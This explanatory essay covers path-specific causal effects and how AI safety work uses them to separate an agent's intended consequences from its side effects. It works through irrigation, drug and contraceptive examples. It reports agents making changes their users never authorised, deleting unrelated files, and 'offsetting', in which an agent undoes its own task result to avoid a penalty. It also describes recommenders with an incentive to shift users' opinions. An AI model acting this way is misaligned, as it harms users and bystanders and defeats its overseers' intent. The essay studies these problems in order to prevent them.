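# Path-specific causal effects as a way to separate an agent's intended consequences from its side effects

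## The problem of side effects and the causal models used to state it

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is any system that chooses actions to score well on an objective. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings during a task that the task did not require. Path-specific causal effects are a statistical tool for dividing the influence of one variable on another according to the intermediate causes it passes through. Some AI safety researchers have adopted this tool, hoping to separate the effects an agent should produce from its side effects.

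Current agents cause side effects, often while succeeding at the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised, such as sending invitations to outside partners when asked only to move a meeting. The figure was 4.1% among tasks with an unambiguous request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same pattern "harmful success" in coding agents, which may delete unrelated files while finishing a harmless job.

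### Which changes should go unpunished

Subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward for whatever it changes would discourage side effects, but it would also penalize changes the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contains two small examples that show this problem. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Broken vases and broken eggs are both irreversible, so a penalty on irreversible change treats them alike, even though the agent can walk around the vase but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A useful penalty therefore has to exempt some changes, and someone has to specify which ones.

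One way is to let the reward do the exempting. At each step the agent in their scheme receives

r − β · d,

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the little time saved by walking through the vase does not cover the penalty, while the large reward for the omelette covers the eggs. This exempts changes by price. Nothing in the formula identifies the eggs as part of the job, and if the reward for arriving quickly were high enough, the vase would become affordable too.

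The penalty can also apply to completing the task. In another of their test environments, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and the penalty keeps adding up. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *low impact* describes a version in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to its former level.

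That page also considers fixing this by exempting every further consequence of accomplishing the task, but this allows too much. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink, and the agent uses a paint made of self-replicating nanomachines. People noticing that their cars are pink is a further consequence of the cars being painted, but so is the spread of the nanomachines, so both would be exempt.

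The designers could also list the changes an agent is allowed to make. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, each task comes with a set of authorised changes, and any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. This method checks whether a change was authorised but doesn't measure how severe its consequences are. It suits an office system, which has a limited number of records to edit. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that acts on rivers or on people's opinions, because the designers would have to foresee the changes one by one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe this as the burden of specifying what not to do as well as what to do.

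The path-specific proposal exempts effects according to the causal route they take. Designers label a route from the action to the outcome a task path if it is part of how the agent is meant to do its job, and an excluded path otherwise. In the pink cars example, the path to people noticing runs through the paint's colour, and the path to the spread runs through the machinery in the paint. The two consequences can therefore be treated differently, even though both follow from the finished task. This works only if the causal model has separate variables for the colour and the machinery.

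### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm influences whether the security company calls. If someone intervenes to change a variable in the graph, the variables downstream of it may change, but those upstream will not.

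The graph records what influences what, without saying how much or in what way. A structural causal model adds this. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set it out, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, such a model has four parts:

- the variables of interest, V;
- a background variable for each of them, which stands for everything the model leaves out;
- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background variable;
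- a probability distribution over the background variables, which makes them independent of one another.

All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables. Once their values are fixed, every other value can be computed by applying the functions in order. This makes it possible to compare two actions in exactly the same circumstances, including the weather and luck, which no real-world experiment can do. The independence assumption is strong because it rules out hidden common causes, such as an unmodelled drought that affects both the soil and the river.

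An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. Hearing a burglar alarm is evidence of a burglar, but setting it off with the test button is not, because the intervention cuts the alarm off from its usual causes. The intervention doesn't change how the alarm affects other things, so the security company may call in either case.

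The potential response Yₓ is the value that another variable Y takes after the intervention. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Doing so affects attendance, and it affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. If l stands for "online", then Aₗ and Tₗ are the attendance and test performance that would result from putting the lecture online, whatever the lecturer actually did.

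### The default action and the total effect

An effect is a difference, so it needs something to differ from. The reference here is a default action, ā, such as doing nothing. The total effect of an action a on an outcome Y is then

TE = E[Y under do(a)] − E[Y under do(ā)],

where E is the average over the background variables. This is the definition in Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the paper from which the AI work on causal routes mostly descends. The total effect takes in every causal path from the action to the outcome.

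It matters that the reference is an action rather than the starting state of the world. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a hungry human will eat a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. An agent penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the human from eating it. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, because the human would have eaten the sushi anyway.

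However, doing nothing is not always the right default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), who define harm in terms of causal models in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that the natural comparison may be a placebo for a medicine, and the standard clinical policy for a negligent doctor. In another of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If Alice is an acquaintance, the default is not to give him the clubs, so she does him no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid, the default is to hand them over, so the same inaction harms him. Choosing the default therefore involves a judgement about what the agent owes to whom, which cannot be derived from the causal model.

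Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. In their example, a doctor prescribes the medication that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default, so by definition there was no harm. The objection seems correct to me as far as it goes, and it also applies to agents, because damage done by the default action never counts against an agent that takes it.

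A comparison with inaction can also miss damage when another agent would act instead. The *low impact* page describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would take over the whole job if the other failed. Each can then conclude that its own inaction would have changed almost nothing and rate its own impact as close to zero, however large their combined impact.

### An irrigation agent

In this invented example, an agent controls an irrigation pump beside a river. It can run the pump (A = 1) or leave it off (A = 0, the default action). Running the pump adds water to the field (W), which is the agent's task. The pump's vibration also loosens the river bank (L). Both the extra water and the loosened bank contribute to damage on neighbouring land (Y).

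The graph has four arrows. Two leave the pump, one for the field water and one for the bank, and from each of these a further arrow leads to the damage. There are therefore two causal paths from the action to the damage, A → W → Y and A → L → Y. A variable in the middle of such a path is a mediator, so W and L are both mediators here. For the functions, take

W = A, L = A, Y = 2W + 3L,

with no background chance, so that every average is a single number. With the pump on, Y = 2 + 3 = 5. With the pump off, Y = 0. The total effect of running the pump on the damage is 5.

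Intervening on the mediators gives different values for the damage. If an engineer shores up the bank while the pump runs, which is do(L = 0), the damage is 2. If a flood loosens the bank while the pump is off, which is do(L = 1), the damage is 3 and the field stays dry. A neighbour who only observes a loosened bank, in a year without floods or engineers, can conclude that the pump has been running.

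The total effect does not show this structure. It would still be 5 if the damage were Y = 5W and the vibration were harmless, so a regulator could not tell from the total effect alone whether to require a quieter pump.

### Decisions and utilities

To represent an agent with a goal, researchers use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node stands for a quantity the agent wants to be large. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones reads the weather forecast and then decides whether to run his sprinkler. The sprinkler is the decision, the forecast is an observation, and the greenness of the grass is the utility.

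A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one by adopting a policy, a rule that maps observations to a choice. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities. Once the policy is in place, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and potential responses apply as before.

In the irrigation case, A is the decision. The crops are represented by a utility node, R = 4W, so a watered field gives the agent a utility of 4. The damage Y falls on the neighbours and is not part of the agent's objective, so it is an ordinary variable. Without further constraints, the agent runs the pump and receives the utility of 4.

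If we subtract the total effect on damage from the reward, running the pump yields 4 − 5 = −1 and leaving it off yields 0, so the agent leaves the field dry, as in the omelette problem. If the water route is a task path and the agent is penalized only for damage that runs through the bank, running the pump yields 4 − 3 = 1, so the agent runs it. The agent would prefer a pump that did not vibrate, since running that one would yield 4.

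### Splitting the reward or splitting the damage

The penalty just described divides the damage by causal path. Other work uses the same arithmetic to divide the agent's reward, so the two approaches are easy to confuse.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide an agent's reward by the causal path that produces it. The standard example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect by scoring each post as though the user's opinions were what they would have been under the default action. The agent then has no incentive to change opinions, but it isn't penalized for changing them by accident, and Farquhar et al. note that it may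 still systematically affect them as a side effect of pursuing something else. This method would not help with the irrigation agent. Its pump affects the crops only through the water, so there is no reward from shaking the bank for the method to remove, and the pump keeps shaking it.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues measure harm by how much better off a person would have been under the default action, counting only the cases where the person would have been better off. They subtract this harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the agent's utility. In their main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest; another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival. The first harms nobody, but with the second, 10% of all patients die when they would have lived untreated.

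In an appendix they restrict the measure to chosen paths. If Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would otherwise have robbed him a moment later, Bob loses the clubs either way. The total harm compared with Alice doing nothing is therefore zero, much as with the two AIs that back each other up. Along the direct path from Alice to Bob, with Eve's behaviour held as it actually was, the harm is the loss of the clubs. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the harm from a medical treatment. It separates patients whom a drug would hurt even if its toxicity stayed at the level of standard care from patients whom the added toxicity makes worse off.

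The two uses also give an agent different incentives. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalize change in general. A recommender penalized for changes in its user's preferences has a reason to keep the user from developing new interests, because these would count as a change from the baseline. A recommender whose reward excludes effects that pass through those preferences has no reason to push them in either direction. Restricting the penalty to certain paths weakens the incentive to prevent change but does not remove it, because the agent still gains by preventing change along those paths. However, a penalty can cover damage to the river bank if someone has found a way to measure it.

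## How an effect is divided along causal paths

In 1976 the philosopher Germund Hesslow described a birth-control pill that affects the risk of thrombosis, or blood clots, in two opposite ways. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that makes clots more likely. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill lowers the risk along a second path by preventing pregnancy. These opposite effects make it hard to say whether the pill causes thrombosis or prevents it.

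The example is close to the facts about real contraceptives. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine gives a rate of 1–5 venous clots per 10,000 woman-years among women who are not pregnant and use no hormonal contraceptive, 3–15 among women on combined hormonal contraceptives, 5–20 in pregnancy and 40–65 after giving birth. Using round figures of 3 for non-users, 9 for users and 12 for pregnant women, the pill raises the risk from 3 to 9 for a woman who would not have become pregnant anyway, and lowers it from 12 to 9 for a woman who would otherwise have been pregnant. If two-thirds of the women would otherwise have been pregnant, the average total effect is zero (6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for every three women), although the pill changes every woman's risk.

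Pearl regards the chemical effect as more useful for science and policy because it is a stable biological relationship. The total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chance of pregnancy, so a figure from one society may not apply in another. Isolating the chemical effect requires a path-specific effect, which is the change in an outcome when only chosen paths transmit the change of action and all other paths carry the default action. The simplest case has one mediator and one direct arrow from the action to the outcome.

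### Two ways of holding a mediator fixed

Pearl's main example is a drug that gives people headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may affect the disease itself or make the drug work better or worse. The drug therefore influences recovery both directly and through aspirin.

The total effect shows how much good the drug does, given how people currently use aspirin. It doesn't tell a doctor whether to recommend aspirin during treatment. For that, the doctor needs to compare the drug with no drug while every patient takes the same amount of aspirin, and then repeat the comparison with a different amount. Let Y(a, m) be the potential response of recovery when an experimenter sets the drug to a and the aspirin to m. The controlled direct effect is

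CDE(m) = E[Y(a, m)] − E[Y(ā, m)],

where ā again stands for the default, here no drug. There is a separate controlled direct effect for each amount of aspirin.

The drug's manufacturer may have another question. If its chemists could stop the drug from causing headaches, would the drug still work? No controlled direct effect answers this, because each one puts all patients on the same dose of aspirin. With the improved drug, patients would go on taking different amounts for reasons of their own, such as a bad back. Setting headaches to zero in the model would not answer it either, since people also get headaches from other causes. The chemists would be removing only the drug's influence on headaches, so each patient would take as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without the drug. Call that amount M(ā). The natural direct effect is

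NDE = E[Y(a, M(ā))] − E[Y(ā)].

The expression Y(a, M(ā)) is a nested counterfactual, which is the value an outcome would take if someone set one variable to what it would have been under a different action. Here, the patient takes the drug and the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The last term needs no nesting because a patient who doesn't take the drug already takes that amount of aspirin.

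Some invented numbers show how the two quantities are related. Suppose that 20% of patients recover without the drug, whether or not they take aspirin. With the drug, 40% recover if they take no aspirin and 70% if they do. The controlled direct effect is then 20 percentage points without aspirin and 50 points with it. Suppose also that 30% of patients take aspirin without the drug and 80% with it, and that their aspirin habits have nothing to do with how well the drug works for them. The drug, with the headaches it causes, raises the recovery rate by 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 points. Without the headaches, it would raise the rate by 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 points. This is the natural direct effect, an average of the controlled effects weighted by how common each level of aspirin is without the drug. Pearl derives this formula for models with independent background variables and no common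 cause of the drug and the aspirin.

The 29-point figure depends on the assumption about aspirin habits. The philosopher Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that two populations with the same average value of the mediator can have different direct effects. If the 30% who take aspirin anyway were mostly people for whom the combination does nothing, the improved drug's benefit would be smaller than 29 points.

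Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we count recovery as 1, the controlled direct effect is 1 with aspirin and 0 without it. The natural direct effect is 0, because he takes no aspirin when he doesn't take the drug. Both values are correct, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin alongside the drug should use the controlled effect of 1. The manufacturer should use the natural effect of 0, because a version of the drug that didn't cause headaches would stop this patient from taking the aspirin he needs.

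### Where the definition came from

In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) worked on the same problem in epidemiology, where researchers want to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effects through an intermediate variable. They called the direct part the pure direct effect. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) give the formula above for it and note that Pearl adopted the definition and renamed it "natural". Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after the 1992 paper because even an experiment that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator cannot in general measure them.

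Robins and Richardson also discuss a third definition, the principal stratum direct effect. This is the effect of the treatment among people whose mediator would have the same value with or without the treatment. It avoids the nested counterfactual, since these people have only one mediator value to consider. However, if the treatment changes everyone's mediator, there are no such people and the effect is undefined. This would rule out the definition for the irrigation pump, which always wets the field and loosens the bank.

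The natural effect also fits some legal questions better than the controlled effect. Pearl quotes a US appeals court, which held in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. "Everything else" includes the applicant's qualifications. A controlled effect would give every applicant the same standard qualifications, so it could miss discrimination that occurs only among applicants with other qualifications. The natural effect leaves each applicant's qualifications as they would have been under the reference value of race or sex, and changes only the race or sex that the employer responds to.

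### Why holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect

If an experimenter holds aspirin fixed, the drug can no longer influence recovery through aspirin, and only the direct effect remains. The experimenter cannot isolate the effect through aspirin in the same way, because the direct arrow from the drug to recovery has no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding the drug fixed blocks both paths, and holding aspirin fixed blocks the path that the experimenter wants to measure.

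Weinberger recounts an example by the philosophers Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober that shows what goes wrong when someone holds fixed a mediator on the path of interest. You call a friend, the phone rings, and the friend picks up. Among cases where the phone is ringing, your call makes no difference to whether the friend picks up. It would be absurd to conclude that your call has no influence, because it works by making the phone ring.

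Pearl's solution is to keep the drug at its default and move the mediator. Withhold the drug, and give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on the drug. The natural indirect effect is

NIE = E[Y(ā, M(a))] − E[Y(ā)].

The patient doesn't take the drug in either term, so any difference in recovery must come from the change in aspirin. This indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable fixed cannot disable the direct arrow.

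The same method works for the pill even if nobody has discovered the chemical. Withholding the pill leaves the chemical at the level it has in a woman not taking the pill, so a researcher can calculate the effect through pregnancy without a variable for the chemical. Weinberger adds that this works only if nothing on the unmodelled path influences pregnancy. If the chemical affected fertility, the model would be missing a common cause of pregnancy and thrombosis.

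Suppose the chemical adds 6 clots per 10,000 woman-years whether or not a woman is pregnant. For a woman who would otherwise have been pregnant, the default risk is 12. Adding the chemical while leaving her pregnant gives 18, so the direct effect is 6. Preventing the pregnancy without adding the chemical gives 3, so the indirect effect is −9. The total effect is 6 − 9 = −3, which matches the fall from 12 to 9 when she takes the pill. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis through the chemical but lowers it more by preventing pregnancy.

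A direct path that can't be blocked by fixing a variable can sometimes be blocked in practice. In one of Pearl's examples, a law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender. If nothing else reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women is an indirect effect that comes from their qualifications. In another, a firm tricks a competitor into believing it has made a decision, while secretly telling its own staff to ignore it. The decision then has an effect only through the competitor's reaction. If the firm instead carries out the decision and conceals it from the competitor, the decision has its effect without that reaction.

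Pearl's 2014 paper uses the hiring example to show why a policymaker might want both quantities. Making employers blind to gender removes the direct effect of gender on hiring, while reforming education addresses the effect through qualifications. Both policies are expensive, so it helps to know in advance which would reduce the disparity more.

### The general definition

With more mediators there are more paths, and a path of interest may share variables with paths that should stay inactive. Pearl handles this by choosing arrows rather than variables. For fixed values of the background variables, the calculation goes as follows:

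1. Choose a set of arrows that make up the paths of interest. Any path that consists entirely of chosen arrows counts as chosen.
2. Compute the whole model under the default action ā, and record the value of every variable.
3. Compute the model again, working from causes to effects. Along each chosen arrow, feed in the new value, starting with the new action a. Along every other arrow, feed in the default value recorded in step 2.
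4. Subtract the outcome of the first computation from the outcome of the second.

Averaging this difference over the background variables gives the average path-specific effect. If the only chosen arrow runs directly from the action to the outcome, this average is the natural direct effect. If the chosen arrows are the two that run through a single mediator, it is the natural indirect effect. If every arrow is chosen, it is the total effect.

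In the irrigation example, W = A, L = A and Y = 2W + 3L, so all three variables are 0 with the pump off. The effect through the water follows the arrows A → W and W → Y. The field receives the new action, so W = 1, and the bank receives the default action, so L = 0. The damage is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. The effect through the bank follows A → L and L → Y instead, so W = 0 and L = 1, and the damage is 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The two effects add up to the total effect of 5.

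Here an engineer could get the same numbers by intervening on variables, for instance by shoring up the bank. This becomes impossible if water also seeps from the field into the bank and loosens it further, which adds the arrow W → L and changes the function for the bank to L = A + 2W. There are then three paths from the pump to the damage, and one may want to know how much damage comes from seepage, along A → W → L → Y.

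The effect of seepage passes through both the field and the bank, so both must change from their default values. The field receives the new action, so W = 1. The bank receives the default from the pump and the new value from the field, so L = 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The damage function receives the new value from the bank but the default value directly from the field, so seepage accounts for Y = 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 units of damage. The direct effect of the water is still 2 and that of the vibration is still 3. Running the pump with every arrow active gives W = 1, L = 3 and Y = 11, the sum of the three effects.

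This calculation uses a wet field as the input for the bank and a dry field as the input for the rest of the damage. No engineer could make a single field both wet and dry, but the definition only requires evaluating two functions in a structural causal model with different inputs. Pearl concludes that controlling the inputs to a causal mechanism may be more fundamental to causation than controlling its output, as an ordinary intervention does. However, data often cannot determine such a quantity, and Pearl gives a graph of exactly this shape as a case where they cannot, even without hidden common causes.

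### Why the parts add up in a linear model

Pearl's 2014 paper works through the linear case with an educational programme that raises students' exam scores, partly by making them do more homework. Let T be the programme, M the hours of homework and Y the score:

M = αT + U_M

Y = βT + γM + U_Y

Here α, β and γ are fixed numbers, and the two U terms stand for everything else that affects homework and scores. When a student joins the programme, T goes from 0 to 1. The direct effect is β, and the indirect effect is αγ, the extra hours of homework multiplied by the points each hour adds. The total effect is β + αγ. For example, if the programme adds 2 hours of homework, each hour adds 3 points and the programme adds 4 points by itself, then the direct effect is 4 points, the indirect effect is 6 and the total effect is 10.

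The path effects add up to the total effect because each input to the score has its own separate term. One more hour of homework adds γ points whether or not the student is in the programme, and the programme adds β points regardless of how much homework the student does. Each path's effect is therefore the same whether the other path is active or at its default. The background terms are also separate, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A gifted student, for example, has the same advantage with the programme as without it.

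The controlled and natural direct effects are therefore also the same in a linear model. The direct effect is β whether homework is held at five hours, at zero, or at whatever each student would have done anyway. Researchers who worked only with linear models thus had little reason to distinguish the two.

The damage function Y = 2W + 3L has this form, so the water causes 2 units of damage whatever the state of the bank. The function doesn't have to be linear for the effects of the water and the bank to add up here. They would still add up if the damage from the water grew with the square of W, because W and L would still have separate terms. If the function included an interaction, such as a term that multiplies W by L, the two effects might not add up to the total.

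### What a path-specific effect measures

Before Pearl's definition, philosophers disagreed about whether the pill's two influences on thrombosis were real. Weinberger reconstructs the debate between Eells and Nancy Cartwright, who both worked with theories in which causes change the probability of their effects. Cartwright argued that when measuring the pill's effect, one should hold pregnancy fixed only for women in whom the pill did not actually prevent a pregnancy. Eells objected that holding mediators fixed in this way can make a genuine cause look irrelevant. He also denied that there was any population in which the pill affected thrombosis in two ways.

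Weinberger thinks both philosophers wrongly treated the question as one about variation within a population, as if the pill had to work through the chemical in some women and through pregnancy in others. A path-specific effect can be defined without such variation, by comparing an individual under the default action with the same individual in a hypothetical situation where only one path transmits a change. The causal functions are the same in both cases. The answer describes what the pill tends to do, whether or not anyone has taken it or had a clot.

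Weinberger's account also explains why the mediator has to take the value it would have had under the default. If one asks how the pill would affect thrombosis if it had no influence on pregnancy, nothing determines what value pregnancy should take, because it no longer depends on its usual causes, and any choice looks arbitrary. The problem disappears if one begins with a particular change, from not taking the pill to taking it, and supposes that only the direct path transmits the change. Pregnancy then stays as it was before the change. A path-specific effect is therefore the difference that a given change of action would make if only that path transmitted it. Weinberger prefers this reading to treating the effect as the path's share of the total, because there may be no clean way to divide the total when paths interact.

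### How the answer depends on the default action

A path-specific effect describes a change from a default action, so it depends on which action is the default. In a linear model, swapping the default action and the new action only reverses the sign of each effect. If the irrigation pump is normally on, switching it off changes the damage by −2 through the water and −3 through the bank. Choosing a third action as the default also changes the size of the effects. If the pump normally runs at half power (A = 0.5), turning it up to full power adds 1 unit of damage through the water and 1.5 through the bank.

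When paths interact, swapping the default can change the size of an effect as well as its sign. Suppose the pill triples a woman's risk of thrombosis instead of adding a fixed amount, and consider again the woman who would be pregnant without it. If the default is no pill, her default risk is 12. Adding the chemical while she remains pregnant raises it to 36, so the direct effect is an increase of 24. If the default is taking the pill, she is not pregnant and her default risk is 9. Removing the chemical without letting her become pregnant lowers it to 3, so the direct effect is a decrease of only 6.

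Weinberger calls the figure of 24 the sufficient direct effect and the figure of 6 the necessary direct effect. The sufficient effect is relevant to a woman who doesn't take the pill and wonders what would have happened if she had taken it and it had made no difference to whether she became pregnant. The necessary effect is relevant to a woman who does take it and wonders what would have happened if she had not taken it and had still avoided pregnancy.

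The contrast is even sharper for Pearl's aspirin patient. If he starts without the drug, the drug's direct effect is 0 because he takes no aspirin. If he starts on the drug, he also takes aspirin, and he would not recover if the drug were withdrawn while he kept taking the aspirin.

Some authors mix the two starting points. The teaching page *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* defines the direct effect as Pearl does, with the mediator at its untreated value, but it defines the indirect effect with the treatment switched on throughout:

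E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(ā))].

With the tripling pill, this makes the indirect effect 9 − 36 = −27, whereas Pearl's formula gives 3 − 12 = −9. The teaching page's indirect effect and the direct effect always add up to the total effect. Its version is therefore equivalent to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which Pearl objects to in the 2014 paper. A quantity defined this way adds no information, and it describes a different direction of change from the direct effect, so the two are hard to compare.

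Weinberger leaves open whether choosing a default is only a practical matter or reflects something deeper about causation. Either way, the default has to be chosen before the calculation because it determines both the action used for comparison and the values that all the other paths transmit.

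## Why the parts do not add up when paths interact

So far the irrigation example has treated the water and the loose bank as separate causes of damage. A loose bank would probably do more damage beside a full field than beside a dry one, since more water can escape through it. An extra term in the damage function represents this:

Y = 2W + 3L + 4WL.

The pump still wets the field and loosens the bank (W = A, L = A), so running it now causes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 units of damage instead of 5. The 4 is an interaction, meaning the effect of one path on the outcome depends on what happens on another path.

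The two path-specific effects are still 2 through the water and 3 through the bank, because each calculation keeps the other path at its default, where the new term is zero. They add up to 5 of the 9 units of damage. Neither effect includes the other 4, which occur only when both paths are active.

### A side effect with two sizes

The calculation for the bank path started with the pump off. An inspector who finds the pump running would start from there and ask how much damage would disappear if the vibration stopped but the watering continued. The field would stay wet, the bank would be firm, and the damage would fall from 9 to 2. The side effect through the bank is therefore 3 if the agent does not do the task and 7 if it does. Similarly, the water adds 2 units of damage when the bank is firm and 6 when it is loose.

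An identity that Pearl proved in 2001 connects these numbers. Treat the bank as the mediator M, and count everything that bypasses it, which here means the water, as the direct effect. Then take the total effect, and add and subtract the damage that would occur if the pump ran while the bank stayed as it is with the pump off:

TE = {E[Y(a, M(ā))] − E[Y(ā)]} + {E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(ā))]}.

The first pair of braces contains the natural direct effect. The second pair compares a running pump that loosens the bank with a running pump that does not. This is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from on to off, with its sign flipped. So

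TE = NDE(from ā to a) − NIE(from a to ā).

In the irrigation example, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect of the reverse change is 2 − 9 = −7. Subtracting the second from the first gives the total effect, 2 − (−7) = 9. Subtracting the direct effect of the reverse change, −6, from the indirect effect, 3, also gives 9. Pearl concedes that these relationships look strange. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

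The choice between 3 and 7 can change what an agent does. If the crops are worth 4 to the agent, it runs the pump when the penalty for damage through the bank is 3, but leaves the field dry when the penalty is 7.

One way to choose the charge is to ask which precautions it should encourage. Suppose the agent could rent a quiet pump that waters the field equally well without shaking the bank. The quiet pump would reduce the damage from 9 to 2, so it is worth renting at any extra cost below 7. An agent that pays 3 for using the noisy pump will refuse to spend 4 on the quiet one, even though doing so would prevent 7 units of damage. By this test the charge should be 7.

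### Harm that neither path causes alone

Now suppose that damage occurs only when the field is full and the bank is loose, so that Y = WL. Running the pump causes 1 unit of damage. Watering the field beside a firm bank causes none, and neither does loosening the bank beside a dry field, so both path-specific effects are 0. A penalty on the bank path, measured from the pump-off default, is therefore 0 despite the damage.

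Pearl's example of a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin has the same structure. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the disease responds only to the two together. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the drug works. Harm can easily take this form too. An office agent might move salary records into a shared folder, as its user asked, and also open the folder to outside guests, unasked. Neither step alone would expose the records.

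Each path alone can also have an effect when the whole action has none. Suppose a full field overflows onto the neighbour's land if the bank is firm, and the river floods in if the bank is loose and the field is dry, but a full field with a loose bank drains harmlessly into the river. Then Y = |W − L|. Running the pump does no damage, yet each path alone has an effect of 1. Penalizing the agent for the bank path would punish it for a flood that never happens. If we measure the bank path with the field already full, its effect is −1, because loosening the bank prevents the overflow.

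Weinberger also mentions a case where either path is enough to cause the outcome. If the damage is 1 whenever the field is full or the bank is loose, each path alone has an effect of 1, and adding the two effects counts the same damage twice. If we instead start with the pump running and block one path at a time, both effects are 0, because the other path still causes the damage.

### Two populations without confounding

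Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, constructed two imaginary populations to show that effects can fail to add up even without poor data or hidden common causes. They were criticising a common practice in epidemiology, in which researchers estimate the effect of an exposure with and without adjusting for an intermediate variable, then attribute the difference to that variable. Heck and Pamuk, for example, used this method to conclude that reproductive factors such as childlessness largely explain why better-educated women have more breast cancer.

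Each population has a randomized exposure, an intermediate and an outcome, all binary. Kaufman and colleagues classified people by three responses to the exposure: that of the intermediate, that of the outcome when an experimenter prevents the intermediate, and that of the outcome when the experimenter forces the intermediate to occur. Each response has four possible patterns (always occurs, never occurs, occurs only with the exposure, occurs only without it), which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 types of person. If no effect is preventive, 18 types remain.

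They then chose the share of each type so that nothing confounded the intermediate and the outcome. If an experimenter had prevented the intermediate in the people who had it, their risk would have matched that of people with the same exposure who did not have it, and the reverse also held. They assumed samples so large that chance played no part.

The first population excludes the six types in which the exposure and the intermediate interact. The total effect is 0.5646, so the exposure causes the outcome in about 56% of people. The controlled direct effect is 0.3793 whether or not the intermediate occurs. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves 0.1853, exactly the share of people in whom the exposure works through the intermediate.

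The second population includes all 18 types, and its total effect is 0.4696. When the intermediate is prevented, the direct effect is 0.1010. Subtracting this from the total gives an indirect effect of 0.3686, but the true share of people whom the exposure affects only through the intermediate is 0.1617 in this case. When the intermediate is forced to occur, the direct effect is 0.5670, which is larger than the total. Subtraction then gives −0.0974, but the true share is 0.0300. Another common method multiplies the exposure's effect on the intermediate by the intermediate's effect on the outcome, which gives 0.1021 and matches neither true share.

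Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that natural effects can be made to add up more generally, but they doubt that these effects are useful for policy. If the natural indirect effect is half of the total, blocking the intermediate would not necessarily prevent half of the cases. In the irrigation example, the bank path's effect of 3 is a third of the total damage, but shoring up the bank would prevent 7 of the 9 units.

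They also object that no programme could give each woman on hormone therapy the breast screening she would have chosen without it. This objection matters less for an agent trained in a simulator, where the designers can feed any input to any function. The warning about blocking the intermediate still applies in full, because designers penalize a side effect to prevent damage.

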